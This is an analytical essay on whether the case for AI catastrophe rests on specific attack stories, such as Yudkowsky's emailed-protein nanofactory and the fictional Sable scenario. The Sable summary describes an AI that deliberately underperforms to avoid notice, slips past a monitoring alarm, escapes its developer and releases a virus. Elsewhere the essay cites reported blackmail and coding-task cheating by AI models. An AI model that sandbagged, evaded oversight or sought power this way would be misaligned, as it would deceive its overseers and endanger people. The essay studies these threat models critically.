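# Does the case for AI catastrophe depend on specific attack stories?

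## The emailed-protein story and what it was meant to show

An AI risk case is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The best-known one holds that a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably be misaligned, meaning that its goals would conflict with what its developers or people in general want. It also holds that such an AI could then carry out a takeover, gaining power that people can no longer reverse.

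People who first hear the case for AI catastrophe often ask how a computer program could cause one. Since 2008 the most familiar answer has been an attack story, a concrete account of the steps by which an AI would gain physical power or do mass harm. In this story, the AI emails DNA orders to a laboratory and has a person mix the resulting proteins to produce a nanofactory, a proposed device that builds molecule-sized machines, including copies of itself. Critics doubt that the plan would work, and some conclude that the case for AI risk therefore fails. Defenders reply that the plan was only an illustration of the general capability claim, which is that an AI far more capable than people would find some way to overpower them. Who is right depends on the story's role in the argument, and much of that is clear from the original texts.

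### The 2008 chapter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted the story in August 2006. He published it in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

In the chapter, the story answers the objection that a very fast mind would gain little from its speed because it would still have to wait for human hands. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that thinks like a human but a million times faster, which he argues physics allows, since neurons are slow and waste most of the energy they use. Such a mind would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds and a millennium in under nine hours. Against the objection, he argues that no law of nature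 limits physical action to a human pace. Molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million operations per second. Drexler's field, molecular nanotechnology, concerns proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Yudkowsky then asks the reader to suppose that our civilisation were locked in a box and could touch the outside world only through arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. He says we would put all our ingenuity into finding the shortest path to faster arms.

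Yudkowsky says he does not know the shortest path an AI could take to full molecular nanotechnology, but he offers one he can imagine. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for chosen functions. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make such molecules to order, and it uses payment, blackmail or deception to get somebody to mix what arrives. The proteins form a crude machine that accepts instructions. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week.

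Yudkowsky surrounded the story with warnings. Two pages earlier, he reminds readers that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often judge the detailed version more probable. Just after the story, he calls it "strictly something I am thinking of" and adds that he might think of a better way with the 19,500 subjective years that a millionfold speed-up would give him in a week. He then compares the AI to a computer intruder who combines several weak flaws in a system to gain full control of it, and who tries another path when one is blocked. In the physical world, the equivalent aim is what he calls rapid infrastructure, which is any means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. Nanotechnology was his leading candidate, but he repeatedly left room for others. A few pages later, the same chapter describes a scenario that doesn't involve proteins, in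 which an AI absorbs the internet and then holds back rival AI projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or persuasion.

Security engineers would recognise the intruder comparison as the beginning of a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, what it can do, and how harm could follow. The adversary here is a very strong optimiser, a system that searches for actions that bring about a goal. The threat model does not specify which actions it would take. The week-long protein plan is one attack story that fits the model, so rejecting that plan does not refute the model.

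In the draft chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) also makes the general claim first, in an early section on the power of intelligence that comes well before any mention of a laboratory. He argues that people who hear the word "intelligence" think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when they should think of the gap between humans and other animals. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he argues, forget that intelligence produced guns. Early humans had no notable claws, teeth or armour, and a lion looking at them could not have guessed that their descendants would drive tanks.

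Yudkowsky later sorted the ways of picturing a smarter-than-human AI into three families, which compare it to a human genius, a civilisation from the far future, or a different species. The protein plan belongs to the second family, since it has the AI quickly inventing what people might invent in a century or more. He called all three unreliable but thought the comparison with another species the closest. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or what goes into making one, and we might be in the same position with a superintelligence. He drew from this the design rule that one should assume the AI has unlimited power. He also remarked that the species comparison does not lend itself to detailed stories, so the picture he thought most accurate does not supply a specific attack story.

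The defenders are right, then, that nobody retreated to the general claim after critics attacked the chemistry. That does not make the general claim true, and in 2008 it rested mostly on a single case, the comparison between humans and other animals.

### The 2022 version and its "lower bound"

Yudkowsky told the story again in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He begins point 2 with the general claim that an AI with high enough cognitive powers and a moderately good channel for influencing the world would not find it difficult to gain overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. He then gives his usual example, nanotechnology. The plan is the same as in 2008 up to the mixing of the proteins, but this time the nanofactory goes on to make tiny machines that copy themselves, spread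 around the planet, hide in human bodies and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky adds that critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve protein folding, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the program DeepMind used to predict protein structures in 2020.

He calls all this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. A lower bound in mathematics is a value that some quantity cannot fall below, and the quantity here is what the AI could do. Write C for the power a superintelligence could get, N for the power that nanotechnology of this kind would give, and W for the power it takes to overpower humanity. The argument is then:

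C ≥ N and N ≥ W, therefore C ≥ W.

On this reading, the story is not a forecast. If a human writer can think of a plan that reaches N, a much better planner should do at least as well, probably with a different plan. N is also not the minimum an AI would need. W could be far below N, in which case the AI could win with much simpler tools.

Suppose chemists established that nobody, however clever, could build machines of this kind. N would then drop out of the argument, and C ≥ W would lose the support it had from N, but it would not become false. The same holds if the machines are possible but an AI could not get them built by email. In that case the first inequality fails, but the physics is unaffected.

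Yudkowsky was more confident in the second telling than in the first. In 2008 he called the pathway "imaginable". In 2022 he wrote that detailed analysis had identified what definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds, and that these are "sufficient to carry the point". *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, tests the lower-bound scenario against the state of the research. That test is relevant to Yudkowsky's argument because he himself presented the lower bounds as sufficient to make his point.

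### Where the story sits in the risk case

An attack story can support only some parts of a risk case, so it helps to have the parts written out. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for exactly this: a canonical source for the argument, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in 2023. He cautioned that people actually come to expect disaster by weighing many lines of evidence, and that no crisp deduction lies behind the expectation. He then gave a structured version anyway. It concerns what he calls STEM-level AGI, roughly an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as human scientists do. Somewhat shortened, it runs:

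1. Motive. Such AIs, if they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. Goals. They will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Capability. Developers will soon scale them up to the point where they understand their situation and could kill all humans if they wanted to.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment (the work of giving AIs the intended goals) or in global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
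5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans, where "early" means within five years of its invention. He qualifies each of his first three premises with "as a strong default", and all three assume that no breakthrough intervenes.

The emailed proteins have no bearing on the first two. Those draw on two ideas that Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) without reference to any weapon. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so making an AI smarter does not by itself make it care about people. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and acquiring resources. Refuting the protein plan would not weaken either idea. Nor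 would a flawless plan for a nanofactory give any reason to think that an AI wants one, and the 2008 chapter itself warns against inferring motive from capability.

That leaves the capability premise, which says that the AI could win if it tried, not that it would try. The story supports only part of this premise. Bensinger divides it into three claims: that some early developers will be able to build AIs this dangerous, that many developers will be able to soon afterwards, and that some of them will actually do it. The last two concern how technology spreads and how careful people are, so the story is relevant only to the first, and it isn't the only argument for that one. Bensinger does cite nanomachines, on the ground that their invention is held up by a lack of thinking rather than equipment. He also points out that anyone with an internet connection can get money and hire people for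 physical work, and that physics has repeatedly turned out to contain exploitable surprises, such as nuclear fission. He concedes that MIRI had never written a canonical account of why it expects such systems to be very powerful. This is a notable gap, since outsiders challenge this premise most strongly, and it probably explains why so much of the discussion has focused on a few lines about proteins.

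Nanotechnology also appears elsewhere in this literature. Yudkowsky and Bensinger both think that somebody will have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and the tasks they have in mind for it often involve nanotechnology. They infer that any AI strong enough to help would also be strong enough to be dangerous, which makes the goals premise harder to escape. A proof that nanotechnology is impossible would therefore weaken that inference too, but only because of the tasks they propose for the AI, since the attack story bears only on capability.

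### Premise, existence proof or illustration

A story can do one of three jobs for the capability premise, and its failure costs something different in each.

The emailed-protein story can be read as a premise that the argument needs. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* reads Yudkowsky this way, saying that some of his assumptions "rest fundamentally" on the AI finding quick ways to replace the humans on whom it depends. Until AIs are self-sufficient, meaning that they can keep their own power, chips and machines running without people, they have reason to behave, whatever their ultimate goals, and researchers can go on correcting them or shut them down. If the story is a premise, refuting it defeats the argument, though the conclusion might still be true. Doubt about any step of the plan also weakens the argument, because every step has to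 work, from the folding of the proteins to the last generation of machines. *For FAI*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "friendly AI", makes a similar complaint. It describes programmable replicators as less likely than superhuman AI itself, and suggests that people bring them in because a detailed future sounds more plausible.

A story can also serve as an existence proof, a worked example offered to show that at least one route is possible. The general capability claim needs only one of several routes to work, so a single sound example would establish it. A single failed example is much weaker evidence against the claim, and its weight depends on how likely the example seemed to work. Imagine a person who is 80 percent confident in the general claim and thinks that, if it is true, a route sketched by a human writer has a 30 percent chance of being workable. (If the claim is false, no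 route works.) On learning that the sketched route fails, this person should drop to about 74 percent. If they had given the sketch a 90 percent chance, they should drop to about 29 percent. So "it was only an example" is a good reply only from someone who never expected much of the example. Even for that person, several failed examples would add up.

Finally, the story can be an illustration that helps the reader grasp a claim argued for elsewhere. Refuting it then leaves the case for risk logically intact, though proponents will want a better illustration. This is the safest position to defend, but it implies that the story doesn't support the claim even if nobody refutes it, which defenders do not always accept. Anyone who retreats to this position has to say what else supports the general claim, and should not count the story's vividness as a reason for confidence.

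In 2008, Yudkowsky used the story partly as an illustration and partly as a modest existence proof, aimed at people who thought a fast-thinking AI would be held back by slow physical work. His lower-bound argument of 2022 is more plainly an existence proof. He nowhere presents the protein plan as the only way an AI could win, so the critics who treat it as a premise of the whole risk case have misread him.

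The nanofactory comes much closer to being a premise for the claims that the catastrophe would be fast and come without warning than for the claim that the AI would win. Point 2 of "AGI Ruin" has the AI easily becoming independent of human infrastructure, and it compares losing to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. Few of the other routes that Yudkowsky or Bensinger mention would do that. An AI that worked through money, hired hands and persuasion might well win eventually, but it would need people for a long time, and they might notice.

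## The view that a general claim about capability is enough

In blog posts in October 2008, Yudkowsky used chess to argue for the general capability claim without relying on any attack story. A weak player facing the world champion can't predict the champion's twentieth move but knows the champion will win. If a contest between people and a superintelligence would be like that, it makes little sense to demand the AI's plan before believing that the AI would win.

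### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Chess players can put numbers on this. The Elo system rates players from their past results. If two ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of zero gives E = 0.5. For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points, E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The calculation doesn't involve any moves, so a person who had never seen a chessboard could use it to bet sensibly on a match.

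The same formula is simpler as a ratio: E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400). Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's advantage by ten. If Ann outscores Bob ten to one and Bob outscores Carl ten to one, Ann should outscore Carl a hundred to one. This could have turned out false, but it roughly holds because chess skill lies more or less along a line.

Yudkowsky wrote a parable on this point, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town amateur, gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master rated at least 2400. A young woman looks up what that would take and tells him he would need a rating of 2330. (This is correct, since a 70-point gap gives the stronger side 0.60 under the rating formula.) Humman protests that no single number could sum up his play, because every player is strong in some places and weak in others. She answers that ratings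 work without anyone having a number inside their head, as long as people who beat the players who beat you will usually beat you too. Yudkowsky seems to be arguing against the hope that humans' particular strengths would let them hold their own against a superintelligence. But the master also says he is sure that Humman knows many things he does not, and that one player can be simply better than another in chess because chess is a smaller universe than the Earth.

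That concession matters because the formula works only under conditions that a contest with an AI would not meet. The rules of chess are fixed, so neither side can invent a new kind of move mid-game. Both sides start with equal forces, and strong players do lose to weaker ones if they give away enough pieces at the start. And d is measured from past games. Humanity and a superintelligence have played none, so nobody has a value of d to put into the formula, and 0.99 is not an estimate of anything about AI. The chess example supports only the more modest claim that a person can have good grounds for confidence about a result while having almost none for confidence about how it will come about.

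In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky uses chess to explain what it means to believe in an agent's intelligence. He is too weak a player to tell the play of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from that of Mr. G, an imaginary lesser grandmaster. If he had to guess the next move, he would name the same one for both players, the best he could see. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. This prediction is vague because it covers a vast number of positions, but a vast number of others would refute it.

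His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, yet he would be just as confident of arriving if the friend lived in a different district and took different roads. But he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

One reader of the post objected that we also know a pinball will drop into the hole at the bottom without being able to calculate its path, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that gravity never makes water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. We can predict where the pinball will end up from the slope, without mentioning a goal, but to predict Kasparov's win we have to know that he wants to win. A third reader saw nothing strange in predicting an outcome without the steps that lead to it. Anyone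 who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. That reader thought we predict Kasparov's win because his track record shows that he can beat ordinary masters.

I think this last comment identifies the hardest problem for the general claim. Our confidence in Kasparov rests on his results.

We have no such results for a superintelligence, so anyone who uses the chess argument needs another reason to be equally confident.

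### Why the plan should be hard to foresee

Another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008 contains a thought experiment about what it means for a strong chess player to be unpredictable. In each position, he estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities, so his forecast for the computer is always the same as his forecast for Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He is pleased when the computer plays a move he thought very unlikely, because it is probably a blunder, but when Kasparov plays one, he expects to lose sooner, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

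Yudkowsky explains that identical forecasts for every move can go with opposite forecasts for the game because nobody can work out every consequence of their own beliefs. A person who could trace each possible game to its end would find the difference somewhere in the moves. Since we can't, we hold a separate belief about the outcome, based on what the player wants and how good the player is.

He later named this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference website for which he wrote many of the entries. As an agent gets more intelligent, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their result. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

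Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the reasoning behind the rejection. A person who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build something that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win. Yudkowsky explicitly says that we can still know some things about smarter minds. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, he argues, they could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

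This gives the defenders a real argument about attack stories. A plan that a human can write down is probably not the plan a superintelligence would choose, so the defenders should not be surprised when chemists find fault with one. But if flaws in human plans are little evidence about what the AI could do, then a human plan that looks good is also weaker evidence about what the AI would do. The defenders' confidence in the outcome then has to come from what they know about the AI and the world.

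### Rich domains

In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent is. So the chess argument applies to the real world only if the world is more like chess than tic-tac-toe.

Yudkowsky calls the chess-like case a rich domain. A domain is rich, relative to us, if it has too many possible strategies, with too little pattern to them, for us to search through all the best ones, and if what we know of its workings does not let us easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. He places the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole at the rich end of his scale.

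He argues that nearly every real problem belongs at that end, including those that look narrow. A chess player who cares only about winning can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, swap pieces while nobody is looking, or drug the other player. None of these is a chess move, but someone playing in a room could do any of them. On this view, the lack of fixed rules, which makes the Elo formula a poor guide to a contest with an AI, favors the AI. But it also gives people, the weaker side, more options, such as switching off the computer.

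*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. An agent can be uncontainable in one domain but not in another. For example, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over.

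In the strong form of uncontainability, we would not recognise the agent's plan as a good one even if we saw it. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might think of running river water past the walls. If somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they would not know the physics behind it.

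Yudkowsky's notes on the subject also include arguments on the other side. The best is that we understand some domains well enough to rule some things out. For example, we know enough chemistry to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also notes that surprising behaviour doesn't by itself show superior ability. A program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they rarely consider, and he thinks most anecdotes about AI systems doing unexpected things fit this description.

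This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the general capability claim. If the world is rich, we can't rule out that the AI would find a way to overpower us, but the general claim is that it would find one. Yudkowsky's working rule is to give at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable to every superintelligence with more options than a machine so restricted that it only reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof. A one-in-three chance is reason enough for an engineer not to trust a containment system, but it is much lower than the near-certainty of defeat that Yudkowsky expresses elsewhere. An AI could also be uncontainable in this sense and still lose.

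### Armies, animals and parents

To get from "we can't rule it out" to "we would lose", defenders need evidence that large gaps in ability usually lead to victory. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, look to history for this evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers whose sixth chapter is titled ["We'd Lose"](#).

According to the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, proponents of this view point to how easily a modern military would defeat any army of the 1800s, and to humans' position among the animals. A tiger can kill a person, but humanity could kill every tiger and has to make an effort not to do so by accident.

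The reviewer finds these comparisons sound but prefers one from family life. Small children who plot against their parents don't know which clues will give them away. They lie to one parent about what the other said, unaware that the parents can text each other. A five-year-old with superglue on both hands is amazed that anyone could work out what happened to the glue. The reviewer suggests that human schemes to trap or trick a superintelligence would look much the same to it.

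All three comparisons support the claim that the losing side often can't foresee how it will lose. They are weaker evidence that intelligence alone decides who wins, because in each the stronger side has much more than intelligence. Modern soldiers would beat soldiers from 1850 because they have modern weapons and an industrial economy to supply them, not because they are noticeably cleverer. Parents own the house and control the money. Human dominance over animals comes closest to winning by intelligence alone, since early humans had no such advantages, but it took a very long time and depended on many generations passing on what they learned. A new AI would start with access to human knowledge, which helps the defenders' case, but it would also start in a world where people own the factories and the weapons.

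### What Sable is for

The same book contains the best-known attack story since the emailed proteins, a three-chapter account of Sable, an AI newly trained by the fictional company Galvanic. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. In one sixteen-hour run on 200,000 chips, it does as much thinking as a person would in about fourteen thousand years, if each string is worth one English word. Galvanic has tested its safeguards on earlier models, but Sable's way of thinking drifts until an alarm fails to go off when it should. The company has given Sable a set of mathematics problems, and it solves a few. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but it holds back to avoid attention.

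Sable escapes Galvanic's control and explores many ways of gaining power. Eventually it releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and people turn to AI for the cures. In the last of the three chapters, it becomes a superintelligence and pushes its technology towards the limits of physics, producing molecular machines, among other things.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They say each choice in the plot may be plausible, but after a handful of choices the whole path is very unlikely. They distinguish hard calls, such as which technology will arrive when, from easy calls, where most paths lead to the same outcome. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose this path because it was plausible and easy to write. The scenario starts soon only because a near future needs fewer invented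 details. They also deliberately made events slow and comprehensible because a realistic pace might seem far-fetched to readers.

They even consider their story less realistic *because* it is plausible, since they expect the real future to sound absurd to us. A truthful account of social media would have sounded just as absurd in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. They also sketch other ways their story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for a decade before somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough. AIs gradually take over more of the economy while people patch problems as they arise, and on an ordinary day the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they work together.

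Most importantly, they say that the arguments in the first part of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". Sable therefore serves as an illustration, which is one of the three jobs a story can do. This position is more cautious than Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument of 2022. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* similarly says that the specific machines in the final chapter are speculative and that only their closeness to physical limits is easier to predict.

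A video retelling of the Sable scenario is a small test of how much the details matter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes made for its own version. In that version, Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies instead of one mind, and retrains itself directly. AI in Context wanted something closer to existing language models, and the changes left the plot intact, as one would expect of an illustration. The retelling kept an AI far more able than the people around it, with goals they did not intend and ways of acting outside the laboratory.

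The paper does sometimes treat stories as evidence. It says that ten or a hundred of them might be more convincing, since readers would see how many paths lead to ruin. But a hundred stories by the same two writers would mostly show what those writers find plausible, and would not be a fair sample of possible futures. The paper's challenge to sceptics is more useful. It invites anyone unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and reports that such stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A sceptic may well disagree about what is realistic, but that is a disagreement about the argument's premises rather than about a particular method of attack, such as a virus.

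Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares. He holds that the claim in their book's title would stand even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because safety requires people to solve many different hard problems at once and under time pressure. He is right that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But if the case rests on the arguments, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, a reader who rejected nearly all of them would need some other reason to believe the conclusion. Kendiukhov's reason is itself an argument about how hard the problems are, so it would have to be among the few arguments the reader still accepted.

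### What the view commits its holders to

People who base the case for AI catastrophe on general capability have to defend four conditions that every route to catastrophe shares, even though they don't have to defend any particular route. If any one of these conditions fails, every route fails, however many there are.

The AI must be far more capable than people in the abilities that decide such a contest. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger argues that the gap will be large because human working memory is tiny, evolution never selected us for science, and engineers can give more computing power to software but not to a brain. He cites Go, where AI went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest. He thinks greater speed, better mathematics or more hardware might each be enough to create the gap. The reviewer in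 The Argument accepts that a general superintelligence would defeat us, but expects the current projects to produce AIs that are superhuman in some respects and well below that level in others.

The general claim also risks being true only by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" for "the whole package" that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's charisma and a soldier's aim. That is a reasonable reply to people who take the word to mean book learning. But in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. He concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If "far more capable"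 already means "able to get its way against opposition", the general claim is true but doesn't establish whether a machine that excels at science and planning would be capable in that sense.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about unpredictable actions and predictable results applies whether or not the two parties' goals conflict. Kasparov's opponent expects to lose because only one of them can win, while the passenger on the way to the airport is glad that the driver is competent. The reasoning supports a forecast of disaster only when combined with the separate argument that the AI would want something incompatible with human survival. The reviewer thinks that most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about that argument.

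The AI also needs some channel to the world, though not necessarily a robot body. Companies already let AI agents run social media accounts and vending machines, and The Argument notes that people copy AI-written code onto their own computers and run it unsupervised. Nobody who holds this view thinks a channel is hard to get in practice. Still, Yudkowsky's exception for the machine that only reports on proofs shows that the condition matters, because a sufficiently narrow channel might leave even a very capable AI with nothing useful to do.

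Finally, the world must contain many powerful options that people have not discovered, and the AI must be able to reach them from where it starts. Past surprises in science make it easy to believe that such options exist, but it is harder to believe that the AI could reach them, because finding a new option may take experiments as well as thought. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that an AI would have to spend time on physical tests, but they doubt this would hinder a superintelligence much. Someone who expects those tests to be slow, expensive and easy for others to notice can accept everything Yudkowsky says about chess and still doubt that the AI would win.

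## The view that a risk case needs a mechanism others can check

Someone who accepts the chess argument but doubts that an AI could reach powerful new options will want to see at least one route worked out. Defenders of the general claim answer that any route they describe is only an example, and that refuting it would do little to weaken their claim. Critics find this frustrating because it seems to leave them nothing to test. They want a mechanism, meaning an account of how an AI would get from what it has to what it needs, detailed enough for others to check for mistakes.

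### What would count against the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the bluntest version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI and whose business would end if Yudkowsky got the policies he wants. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of filling *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with parables instead of clear premises and a theory that data could refute. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems earlier than a hostile superintelligence, which they agree it would be unreasonable to ask to see. If the theory only makes predictions about future superintelligences, they call it functionally unfalsifiable, since nothing observed beforehand could count against it.

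Most of their examples concern what AIs want rather than what AIs could do. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of behaviour as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic outbursts by Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are rare and recognisably human failings. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, yet as of November 2025 people had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight because companies train AIs to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker's home-made cookies are part of a poisoning plot, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

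Suppose a well-meaning AI always behaves well in a test, and a hostile one behaves well 99 percent of the time because its training taught it to. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an AI is hostile should lower that only to 49.7 percent after one good result, whereas one bad result would show that the AI is hostile. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as telling and good behaviour as nearly worthless. But good results add up, and after a hundred independent ones the chance of hostility should be about 27 percent. They stop adding up only if the tests aren't independent, for instance because a hostile AI recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. That could be true, but it is a further claim about AIs, and researchers can look for evidence of it.

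The capability premise is harder to test. The general claim is that some route to overpowering people exists, and no list of failed routes can refute it, because another route might still work. A general law could refute it, just as the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine without patent examiners having to find the flaw in each one. For example, someone could show that every route to decisive power needs something an AI couldn't get, such as years of uninterrupted experiments. Rebutting one story at a time is therefore a slow way to challenge the claim, and defenders who want to be believed should say which general findings would change their minds.

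Barnett and colleagues come closest to this when they question Yudkowsky and Soares's sharp distinction between the time before an AI could kill us and the time after. They expect a long period in between, when AIs would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world. AIs in that position would sometimes get around their safeguards and sometimes fail, and people would learn from both. A defender could commit in advance to a prediction about this period, for example that AIs' success rate will rise steeply as they become more capable than the people and programs that monitor them, whatever the task.

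Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such observations to settle much. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the security and law site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports their view that an AI too weak to kill anyone operates under different conditions from one that could. They compare relying on safety methods that worked for the weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect the two conditions to differ so sharply. The comparison also supports the critics somewhat, since engineers learn a great deal from tests on Earth, even if some probes still fail.

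Collier makes a more precise charge in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. Collier worries about superintelligence too, but finds the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because Yudkowsky and Soares use facts that support it and turn to pure reason when the facts don't. For example, they argue that AIs will have alien values because engineers grow them through training instead of designing them line by line. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would design AIs, and he reached the same conclusion by another argument. If learning that AIs are grown should make us more worried, then learning that they are designed should have made us less worried. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that each method fails for its own reasons, but then the discovery that AIs are grown adds little to their argument.

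Collier also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and it has spent plenty of time there. So at least that part of his theory was falsifiable, but it bothers Collier that the failed prediction didn't change the conclusion. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. He is right about the capability premise, which concerns who would win once a large gap in ability exists, however slowly it opened. But Collier is right that much of the rest depends on the details. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier traces this proposal to specific beliefs that don't follow from the general claim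 alone, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter.

### Hidden aliens

Reasoning from unknown means may also justify unreasonable fears. If a critic finds that no known way for an AI to overpower people would work, a defender of the risk case might reply that the AI would use a way nobody has thought of. The critic might answer that, by that standard, we should also fear hidden aliens. Astronomers may see no sign of them because they are hiding or communicating by some method we don't know.

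The comparison is less damaging than it looks. A hostile agent that destroys us has to arrive, has to want something incompatible with our survival, and has to be able to win:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrives) × P(hostile, if it arrives) × P(wins, if it arrives and is hostile)

The appeal to unknown means bears only on an attacker's chance of winning, and that chance is high for aliens too. A hostile civilisation that could cross the space between stars would probably beat us, and few people would need to know what weapons it had to agree. We don't worry much about aliens because we have no reason to expect any soon, whereas several large companies are openly trying to build very powerful AI. So the defender can apply the same reasoning about unknown means to both and still be much more worried about AI.

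The critic's example does show that it is a mistake to use the unknown to explain away missing evidence at some other step. Believers in hidden aliens do this about whether the aliens have arrived, and people who hold that today's AIs are already hostile but conceal it perfectly do it about whether the AIs have a motive. The cookie example is aimed at the second group. It is reasonable to think that a much stronger opponent could surprise us, but much less reasonable to treat the lack of any sign of an opponent as exactly what we should expect to see.

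Failed examples still count against the general claim, even though there may be means of attack nobody has thought of. The imaginary person who began 80 percent confident in that claim dropped only to about 74 percent when one sketched route failed, but five failures for unrelated reasons would lower that confidence to about 40 percent. The drop would be much smaller if all five failed because of the same mistaken idea in chemistry. Critics therefore weaken the claim most when they find different faults in very different kinds of route.

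### Regression to the inscrutable

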